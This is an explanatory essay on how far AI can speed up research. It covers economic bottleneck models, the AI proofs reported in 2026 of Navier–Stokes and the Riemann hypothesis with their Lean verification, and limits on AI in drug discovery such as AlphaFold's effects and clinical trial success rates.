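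*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a related distinction for AI research between greater efficiency, which lets the same chips supply more AI work, and greater capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In Jones's terms, efficiency raises λ and capability lowers ρ. This weakens the argument from copying, because adding copies of a model doesn't expand the range of tasks it can do.

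### More capable people in the same equation

Jones applies the model only to machines, but one can put augmentation into it by multiplying H in equation (8) by some number h. The cost of human work, w/H, then falls to 1/h of what it was, and the speed-up with the same numbers is

speed-up = [1/3 + (2/3) × h^(−1/2)]^(−2)

If researchers become twice as productive, the pace rises by a factor of about 1.54. This is more than the 1.44 from infinitely capable AI that does half the machine tasks. Researchers four times as productive would give 2.25, the same as infinitely capable machines at all the tasks machines do now. With infinitely capable people the ceiling is 9, because a third of the spending was on machines and they haven't improved. (This assumes that people leave the machines' tasks to the machines. Jones's model formally allows people to do any task, and once h exceeded 4 they would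 be the cheaper option. That might happen with some calculations, but nobody can stand in for a telescope by thinking harder.)

A small gain in researchers' productivity speeds up research more than the same percentage improvement in AI, because people account for more of the spending. If researchers become 1 percent more productive, research goes about two thirds of a percent faster. A 1 percent improvement in AI that does half the machine tasks adds only a sixth of a percent. But software can improve a hundredfold, while nobody knows how to make researchers even twice as productive. The scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues said AI saved them about seven hours a week. If they work 40 hours and spend all the saved time on research, they become about 20 percent more productive and research goes about 13 percent faster.

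The calculation also holds wages fixed. The equation contains the ratio w/H, so if researchers who are twice as productive also cost twice as much, a given budget buys no more progress. Enhanced scientists would probably be in great demand, and their higher wages would offset some of the gain for whoever pays them. The same is true of AI if the companies that sell it raise their prices as it improves.

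In the model, an AI tool raises H if it makes a researcher faster at her own tasks. If she hands it a task and takes back the result, it raises γ, even though she still directs the project, because Equation (8) accounts for who does the work and at what cost, but not for who is in charge. The two routes also have the same ceiling. If the other equipment didn't improve, infinitely capable people with infinitely capable AI tools would make research 36 times as fast, and so would AI that had replaced people altogether.

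### How strong are the bottlenecks?

All these ceilings assume that θ is −1. Jones's main evidence for this value is a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how a research team's success depends on its members. They analyzed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and found a θ below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. But they compared teams with different people, not different machines, and a weak coauthor may hurt a paper for reasons that have nothing to do with slow equipment. Jones acknowledges the difference and says the same principles apply, which is plausible but leaves the value of θ uncertain.

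He also suggests asking whether progress exploded when some important task became vastly easier. A large regression that would take him a lifetime by hand takes a computer a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy doesn't seem to be improving dramatically faster. By his rough figures, computers now do about 10^17 times as many calculations per dollar as fifty years ago, while economy-wide productivity has about tripled.

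This argument holds only if the remaining problems are no harder than the old ones. If they are harder, as Bloom and colleagues believe, computers may have made researchers much faster while the visible pace of discovery barely changed. Jones also admits that it's hard to know how to measure progress in economics.

*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) finds weaker bottlenecks. It uses American data from 1968 to 2019 to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research equipment and research labor, which measures how readily one can replace the other. If σ is below 1, each limits what the other can achieve. The estimate is 0.7 to 0.8, which is equivalent to −0.43 to −0.25 for Jones's parameter, θ = 1 − 1/σ.

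The table shows how the speed-ups change if everything else in Jones's example stays the same.

| Change | θ = −1 | θ = −0.43 | θ = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers twice as productive | 1.54 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Infinitely capable machines at their present tasks | 2.25 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| Infinitely capable people | 9 | 39 | 243 |
| Infinitely capable AI that takes over 90 percent of people's tasks, with half the machine tasks unimproved | 18 | 128 | 1,400 |
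| The same, with all machines improved | 225 | 8,300 | 760,000 |

The strength of bottlenecks hardly matters when deciding whether to make researchers twice as productive, but it matters a great deal for superintelligence. Economists disagree only modestly about that strength, yet the estimated speed-up from superintelligence ranges from 18-fold to 1,400-fold depending on whose value is used. Both the largest figures and the smaller ceilings deserve little confidence, because they extend estimates from ordinary changes in research spending to machines that don't exist.

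The conversion is also rough. Machines took over many research tasks between 1968 and 2019, and if the estimate partly reflects this, bottlenecks at any one time are stronger than it suggests. Growiec and colleagues find weaker bottlenecks, but they argue that American research has been short of equipment, not of researchers or ideas. The stock of research equipment grew faster than the number of researchers (3.4 percent a year against 2.1), yet the effective supply of equipment still lagged behind. If they are right, the remedy is better laboratories, which neither cleverer people nor cleverer AI provides directly. Their view that ideas haven't become harder to find depends on counting patent applications, which rose by about 1 percent a year per researcher. Measured as a percentage of the patents already in force, each researcher's output fell by about 1.3 percent a year.

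### A bottleneck in AI research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how much computing limits AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from years between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies responded by buying much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that researchers and computing can largely replace each other. Limited computing would then not cap how much extra intelligence could speed up research.

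But the models were growing too, so a test on a model near the leading size took more computing power each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could run, instead of its total computing power, they estimated an elasticity of about zero. At that value, extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

These results are about as far apart as they could be, and the data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, and assumed that every company had always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make their near-zero estimate badly wrong. They also considered only two inputs, researchers and computing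 for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list data, computing for training and computing to run the AI researchers as other inputs that could each become a bottleneck.

### What the model holds fixed

Jones's formulas assume a fixed list of tasks, but a better researcher may avoid some of them. Whitfill and Wu point out that careful design can replace many experiments. For example, if researchers can predict how a large AI model will behave from a model one thousandth the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. If AI becomes better than people at such predictions, experiments will limit research less than the formulas imply. In the case with a ceiling of 18, choosing experiments better might make each hour of instrument time twice as informative, which would raise the ceiling to about 29. If each hour were ten times as informative, the ceiling would be about 70. This is probably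 the best reason to think Jones's figures are too low for a true superintelligence, though nobody has measured how large these gains could be.

The list of research tasks can also grow. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers transformed important parts of particle physics, while people kept doing a high share of the work. New instruments can create new jobs for people, such as deciding what to look for in the data, and unreliable AI creates the job of checking its output. A score of 98 percent is very good on an exam, which adds up correct answers, but Jones notes that the other 2 percent can ruin a research project. A high exam score can therefore overstate the share of tasks that AI has taken over.

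Jones would like researchers to measure that share directly, field by field. His example is PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, with the work divided into 8,316 tasks. The best system could do 21 percent of them. That figure is now old, but the method would give an estimate of γ for any field whose work can be divided into tasks this way. Researchers could also estimate θ for the same field, instead of borrowing it from studies of teams, by deliberately varying how well some of the tasks are done.

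The model also leaves out duplicated effort, so in equation (8) doubling the budget doubles the pace. If doubling the effective effort instead raised the pace by only 41 percent, every speed-up above would shrink to its square root. The gain from researchers twice as productive would fall from 1.54 to 1.24, and the 18-fold ceiling to about 4. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies the same concern to AI that improves itself, since adding AI researchers may not help as much as past growth suggests.

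The formulas give only the initial speed-up. If each advance makes the next one harder, the speed-up from a one-time improvement in intelligence fades. In a field like chip research, where research productivity falls by about 7 percent a year, about half the extra speed from a 2.25-fold jump would be gone after five years, even if the number of researchers kept growing as before. The lasting benefit would be a head start of about 12 years. Researchers twice as productive would give a head start of about 6 years, and an 18-fold jump would give about 42 years.

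Jones points out that AI could matter a great deal without being transformative. In his most hopeful example, productivity growth rises from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, about 1.44 times the original rate, which would make people in 150 years about 50 times as rich as now. But AI would have to keep improving for the whole 150 years to sustain that growth as ideas get harder to find.

### Economists and forecasters who disagree

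Bottlenecks may also slow progress a second time, outside the laboratory. In what Jones calls "double averaging down," the slowest tasks hold back each research field, and the fields that improve least then hold back the economy. For example, people spend more on restaurant meals than on computers because computers have become so cheap while cooking and serving have hardly changed.

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find the same pattern in American history. In the sectors they studied, machines' productivity at a given task rose at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from workers who improve slowly to machines that improve quickly, while the tasks people still do limit overall growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only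 after machines have taken over the vast majority of these limiting tasks.

The resulting forecasts can be modest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports one in which AI raises output by 4 percent by 2040 and an explosion in growth becomes detectable some time after 2100. Coey thinks economists and AI researchers differ largely because of how seriously economists take weak links.

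In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), the blogger Peter McCluskey calls much of a talk by Charles Jones sensible but expects much faster growth. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the economy grows 13 percent a year by 2040. McCluskey expects at least 30 percent, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

Some economists also expect automation to overcome the bottlenecks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Tom Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others and greater wealth pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this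 if tasks are automated fast enough. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, earlier work by Aghion and colleagues found instead that the sectors hardest to improve would keep growth within bounds even if AI took over the generation of ideas.

That condition conflicts less with Benjamin Jones's model than it seems to. His ceiling for infinitely capable machines is 2.25/ρ², so its growth depends on how quickly ρ falls. If AI took over half of people's remaining tasks every year, the ceiling would quadruple every year, and bottlenecks would soon stop mattering much. If AI took over 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling would rise by only about 11 percent a year. In either case, as long as half the machine tasks didn't improve, research could never go more than 36 times as fast as now.

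## What does AI's record in mathematics show?

In 2026, AI solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. This is the best evidence so far that machines can do the hardest intellectual work in a science. But people chose the problems, and in the two most famous cases mathematicians supplied an important part of the approach. Many of the new proofs are so long or so badly written that nobody understands them yet.

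### An unusually favorable test

Nearly all the work in mathematics is thought. Nobody has to grow cells or wait for patients to recover, so under Jones's model mathematics should gain more from greater intelligence than almost any other field. Computers can also check proofs. If AI had failed to speed up mathematics, it would be hard to believe that it could speed up biology. Its success in mathematics is weaker evidence that it can, because biology has bottlenecks that mathematics lacks.

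In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer. Lean is the most popular language for this and has a large library of verified mathematics called Mathlib, according to Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*.

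Formal proofs can be enormous. In September 2026, an Anthropic model put a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on a Lean proof of the same theorem, reported the result on his blog in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The AI's proof had 13 million lines, and he could check it only after Anthropic lent him a computer with 500 gigabytes of memory.

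Buzzard warns in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. He lists four questions, which Torres summarizes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026): whether the formal statement matches the theorem mathematicians have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean itself.

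A computer can largely settle the last three questions, but the first depends on what people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this mistake at once. But just stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, and a mistake in that code would be much harder to see.

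### September: the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a yes would have meant that the equations sometimes fail to describe real fluids. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

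The official problem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Howlett writes in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that most experts leave the force out because they assume it makes no difference. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realized that the force might be what makes the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year developing the idea with help from language models. On August 15, 2026, they proved that the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, break down under a smooth force.

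OpenAI began its own attempt on September 1, after hearing a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Some groups of agents tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations with no outside force, and proved that these break down too.

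The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights and share them between groups. About 88 hours after the launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to put it into Lean.

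OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The result therefore owes much to the agents' speed and to running many copies, as well as to each agent's ability.

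Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that the company had used the pair's prompts or proofs. According to the article, OpenAI's approach was very different from theirs on the Euler problem but similar on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

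The AI had human help even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate. The rumor suggested that a Millennium problem was within reach, and the agents could consult a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. But the agents produced a full proof in under four days, when Buckmaster and Alpöge did not yet have one. In November, the pair announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force.

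### October: 722 manuscripts

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch counts 372 problems that the model solved or made progress on, about 9 percent of those it was given.

People contributed much less here than to the Navier–Stokes proof. They posed the problems, and OpenAI chose which ones to try, but nobody steered the work on most of them once it began.

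About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts without it because of a sign error. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Nobody had finished the remaining checks in November, though Buzzard has no reason to expect them to fail.

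### November: the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians can estimate how many there are up to any given size. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if he was right, mathematicians have the best possible limit on how much the number of primes can differ from the estimate.

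In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On November 20, Alpöge released a proof he and Claude had found together.

Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis and had studied the tools he thought it might need. He recalls starting with two ideas that worked in a much simpler setting and guiding Claude to the corresponding setting in the real problem. Claude then increasingly took the lead, often in an area of number theory that Alpöge says he has not mastered. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

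The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined carefully. Several separately written programs then checked the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one.

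The certification covers the Riemann hypothesis itself. Alpöge also proved a broader version, the generalized Riemann hypothesis, for a family of related functions. Rubinstein (2026) checked both parts separately in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found no errors.

| Case | Source of the main approach | What people did during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Earlier human work on outside forces, and the agents | Divided the agents into groups, chose the target, shared insights |
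| 722 manuscripts | Mostly the model | Usually wrote one prompt |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude | Alpöge guided Claude for months, but Claude led toward the end |

The most famous of these results came from an expert working closely with AI, but that doesn't show how much the expert mattered. Claude failed without Alpöge in August and succeeded with him in November, but the model may also have improved in between. A fair test would give the version that succeeded the same problem without his guidance.

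### How much faster is mathematics moving?

FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, consists of very difficult math problems whose answers a computer can check. Leading models initially solved under 2 percent of them, according to the paper by Glazer and colleagues that introduced the benchmark. The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved about 25 percent. By September 2026, models had reached 94 percent, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32 percent by the end of the year.

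OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the questions, so outsiders had reason to doubt the early scores. Models have now solved nearly all of the problems, so the benchmark can't measure much further improvement. Its questions also have known answers, so a high score doesn't show that a model can solve open problems.

In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of famous unsolved problems to count how many problems people or machines solved each year. They solved about three a year on average from 2015 to 2025, all without AI. In 2026 they solved 13, all with AI, although Wikipedia had not yet listed three of these. The increase is fourfold, but the numbers are small. One of the 13 is also a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which physicists would still have to test.

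These counts can exaggerate what AI would do on a typical problem, because companies choose which problems to attempt and which results to announce. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao (2026) complains that most of the evidence about AI's ability has this kind of bias, and that companies often don't disclose how many attempts or how much human help a success required. The October release is more informative because outsiders know roughly how many problems the model attempted. But the 9 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI chose. If staff picked ones that seemed to suit AI, the figure for all open problems would be lower.

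Tao describes a better-controlled test, the First Proof project. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online, and experts refereed the answers of four AI systems that were publicly available in May 2026. Seven of the ten problems received an acceptable proof from at least one system, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This is much higher than 9 percent, but a problem counted if any of the four systems solved it. The problems were also known to be solvable, whereas people had presumably tried and failed to solve many of OpenAI's 4,000 problems.

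The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain by selection than AI's earlier successes in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that one could reasonably ask whether the earlier successes were on famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result that would show AI had become dangerously capable. A week before the proof, forecasters expected a solution in 2035.

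One success on a problem named in advance doesn't mean that AI can solve whatever people give it. Four Millennium problems are still open, though OpenAI tried all of them in September. These failures are only weak evidence of a limit, because the company moved agents away from the four problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

### Does a proof count if nobody understands it?

McBurnett reports that four days after Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge and Claude also produced a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and they didn't publish it. Alpöge admits that he released the proof before mastering the mathematics around it.

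Tao anticipated this situation in his July lecture. He argues that solving a problem involves five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians absorb the result and use it in their own work, and fitting it into the standard theory of the field, often with a better proof. AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, so Tao expects proofs to pile up at the later ones, much as untested hypotheses do in laboratories.

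Tao thinks the last stage is the slowest and most valuable. Many applications become possible only after mathematicians have put a theory into its best form, and today's AI learned its mathematics from theories that people had organized this way. If new proofs go undigested, later discoveries may become harder for both people and machines. He therefore suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, a standard the Riemann proof doesn't yet meet.

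Lean can't solve this problem by itself. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that rushing it would probably do lasting damage.

A proof can be useful before anyone understands it. For a century, mathematicians have proved theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of these now hold unconditionally. But almost everyone already believed the hypothesis, so most of the hoped-for benefit lay in new ideas, which no one has yet extracted from the code. An unread proof is more informative when it overturns what people believed. In July, for example, Alpöge used AI to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which most mathematicians had thought was true.

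In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer go further than Tao, arguing that science exists to help people understand the world as well as to produce useful solutions, so scientists will still have plenty to do if machines solve problems faster. They point out that more people play chess than ever, although computers have long been unbeatable, and that nobody thinks less of marathon runners because cars are faster.

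These comparisons explain why people may want to keep doing mathematics, but they don't show that progress depends on people doing it. Chess players and runners value the activity itself, whereas patients care mainly about whether a treatment works, even if no scientist can explain why. Similarly, a proof that nobody reads still solves a problem and may lead to better outcomes.

### Can AI do the explaining too?

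AI has already begun to make the Riemann proof easier to understand. McBurnett lists work people did on the proof in the ten days after its announcement. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut it to about 300,000 lines, roughly one fifty-eighth of its original length, and wrote a reading guide. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the argument, with links to the Lean code. Jimmie Adriazola directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that identifies the steps accepted without verification.

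None of this yet amounts to full understanding. Rubinstein's own guide, which he wrote with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements that it doesn't prove. Even the shortened Lean proof is far longer than anyone would normally read. But people produced these aids within days, while mathematicians often take years to understand a difficult proof.

AI's explanations are uneven. Tao finds that AI tends to dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the original ones. He also thinks an explanation can be too smooth. When human authors struggle with a step, they often slow down, add a careful lemma or apologize, which shows readers where the difficulty lies. AI can remove those signs along with the typos. Some of the unreadable writing may come from haste. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), even experts found most or all of OpenAI's October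 papers hard to read, but Claude produced a better-written version of one when somebody asked for it.

AI can also help people check human work. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean and found 293 false statements. They also showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. This is augmentation in the ordinary sense, since the tools let people find in days problems that might have taken referees months or years.

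AI may be able to build on a proof before people understand it. Within ten days, the company Axiom extended Alpöge's method to a still broader version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, although the result depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized in Lean. If this becomes common, AI could keep solving problems while human understanding falls further behind. Mathematicians would then have less and less basis for deciding what to work on next, and the augmentation route depends on them to make that decision.

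### Fields without a proof checker

The Navier–Stokes case suggests that AI's ability to reason doesn't depend entirely on automatic checking, since the agents found their proof before another model translated it into Lean. The October papers without Lean code also suggest this, as OpenAI has withdrawn only three of roughly 400. But experts haven't examined all the others closely, so the true number of errors could be much higher.

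Checking matters more when AI makes many attempts and most of them fail. In mathematics, a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time. But suppose AI made 4,000 scientific proposals, 9 percent were right, and researchers couldn't tell which. They would have to test about 11 proposals for every success, and each test might take months. The October method would work much less well in such a field unless AI also became good at picking out its best ideas.

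Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including research that makes AI itself better. Algorithm design is another good candidate, because researchers can prove how an algorithm performs and then run it. In November, OpenAI proved exactly how fast the number of steps needed to multiply large tables of numbers must grow as the tables get larger, a question open since 1969. But a method that is faster in theory may save time only on tables far larger than anyone uses.

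In the physical sciences, a correct proof answers only part of the question. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that the equations can break down, but not what a real fluid would do at that point. Pagel also describes a candidate theory of quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran developed over several months with GPT-6 Astra. A computer could check that the theory's mathematics is consistent, but only observations can show whether the theory describes nature.

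## What limits AI in medicine and other experimental sciences?

The slowest steps in medical research are tests on living things, especially patients, and faster thinking does little to shorten them. AI has made it much quicker to predict and design proteins, but this hasn't yet produced a noticeable increase in new medicines. Greater intelligence could help most by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. This would require data that nobody has collected yet, and regulators and funders would still decide how quickly trials can run.

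### From target to approval

Drug developers usually start with a target, typically a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that binds to it, then adjust the molecule until it is potent and stable enough to use. After safety tests in animals, researchers run phase 1 trials to look for a safe dose in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials test for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in a thousand or more. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the results.

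The figures in the table are industry averages. Those for the first two steps come from a 2010 study of drug companies' productivity by Paul and colleagues, and the rest come from the trade group BIO's analysis of trials between 2011 and 2020.

| Step | Typical time | Share that succeed | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 years | 51 percent | Thinking, chemistry and tests on cells |
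| Animal tests | 1 year | 69 percent | Animals and elapsed time |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52 percent | Volunteers and regulators' permission |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29 percent | Patients, elapsed time and funding |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58 percent | Many more patients, elapsed time and funding |
| Review | 1.3 years | 91 percent | Regulators |

Developing a drug takes about 16 years, and only about 3 percent of projects succeed. If AI did the first step instantly, a successful drug would still take 11.5 years. AI can also shorten paperwork and help find patients. The physician Bess Stillman told New Hampshire legislators that recruiting and keeping patients is the biggest bottleneck in clinical trials. Her husband, who had cancer, felt able to make only two or three more trips for trials.

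Drug failures may limit progress more than slow trials do. For each drug that regulators approve, about 13 enter phase 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the three phases need 50, 200 and 1,000 people. Each approval then requires about 3,900 participants, most of them in trials of drugs that failed or in repeated attempts at phase 3. If AI could predict which drugs would work, each approval would need only 1,250, so the same number of participants could support about three times as many approvals, even if no single trial went faster.

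### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold is the best-studied case of AI removing a bottleneck in biology. Before its release, working out one protein's structure could take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, Google DeepMind published hundreds of thousands of predicted structures at once. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examines what researchers did next.

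Biologists used AlphaFold's predictions to help with experiments rather than replace them, and the number of experiments hardly changed. To turn X-ray measurements into a three-dimensional model, biologists can start from the known structure of a similar protein or from a predicted structure. According to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary of the study, the use of such starting points rose by 21 percentage points among proteins with no similar structure on record. By the end of the study period, more than half of the models of those proteins started from an AlphaFold prediction.

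Hill and Stein then compared proteins that had no experimental structure, which gained a great deal of new information in 2021, with proteins that already had one and gained little. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the second. Some of this work may have shifted from the second group to the first, so total research may have grown by less. But research moved toward less-studied proteins, the opposite of the crowding that Hao and colleagues found among AI papers in general.

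Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early drug research. In the three years after the release, scientists didn't test more potential drugs against the newly predicted proteins. The data are noisy, and companies keep many of their tests secret, so Hill and Stein could have missed a modest effect. They suggest that biologists must first learn more about what these proteins do.

A more favorable study for the Innovation Growth Lab (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) found that researchers who build on AlphaFold submit 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures than comparable researchers, and that papers linked to it are twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. But those researchers published only 2.5 percent more papers. Google DeepMind supported the study, though the Lab kept control of the methods and the report.

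The two studies may not conflict. Biologists who adopt AlphaFold may be more active to begin with, so their output could be high while the total stayed flat. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared people with similar earlier careers to reduce this problem, but they describe their results as associations. Hill and Stein's comparison of proteins is better evidence of AlphaFold's effect.

AlphaFold is a specialized tool that depended on experimental biologists, because DeepMind trained it on protein structures they had deposited in a public database over about 50 years. Few other areas of biology have this much clean data, a clear question, and a reliable way to check the answer.

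### Proteins designed by a general model

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can reason and write code to design proteins that don't exist in nature. In one example, a model proposed two ways a small protein might attach to a receptor in the immune system, then wrote programs to explore shapes that would fit.

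*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 35 of 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs (10.9 percent) bound to their targets in laboratory tests, with at least one success for each of five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported 19 percent. Nobody ran the two tests side by side, so some of the difference may come from laboratory methods.

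This test's result came from a combination of a general model, specialized tools and people. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, while specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava helped with the laboratory work.

The models did much better at modifying antibodies that already worked. They redesigned the binding parts of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of 182 versions bound. For five antibodies already used as treatments, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments still bound. These high rates are less surprising because the models started from antibodies that already fitted their targets.

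OpenAI also says that its newest internal model beats RFdiffusion on MotifBench, a computer test of protein design, by 43.7 percent to 27.8 percent. Laboratory tests will have to confirm this. In earlier work with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI itself warned that computer-only tests of protein models often have limited value.

An 11 percent success rate is useful at this stage because binding tests are quick and fairly cheap, and a laboratory needs to test only about nine designs to find one that binds. If only 11 percent of the drugs entering phase 3 worked, trials would waste enormous sums and give many patients drugs that don't help them. A protein that binds is still at the beginning of the 16-year path, since it may be toxic, break down too quickly or hit a target that has little effect on the disease.

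### AI-discovered drugs in patients

No drug labeled as AI-discovered had reached the market when Transformer, a news site about AI, reviewed the field in 2026. But companies have put dozens into trials, which provide some evidence of how well AI selects drug candidates.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase 1, well above the average of 52 percent. In phase 2, where most drugs fail, 4 of 10 had succeeded, compared with an average of 29 percent. With only ten drugs, however, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

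The pattern makes sense because Phase 1 mostly tests safety, and AI has good data on which chemicals are toxic. Phase 2 tests whether hitting the target helps the patient, and AI has far fewer examples of this to learn from. Selection may also contribute, because some of these companies chose targets that others had already shown to be promising.

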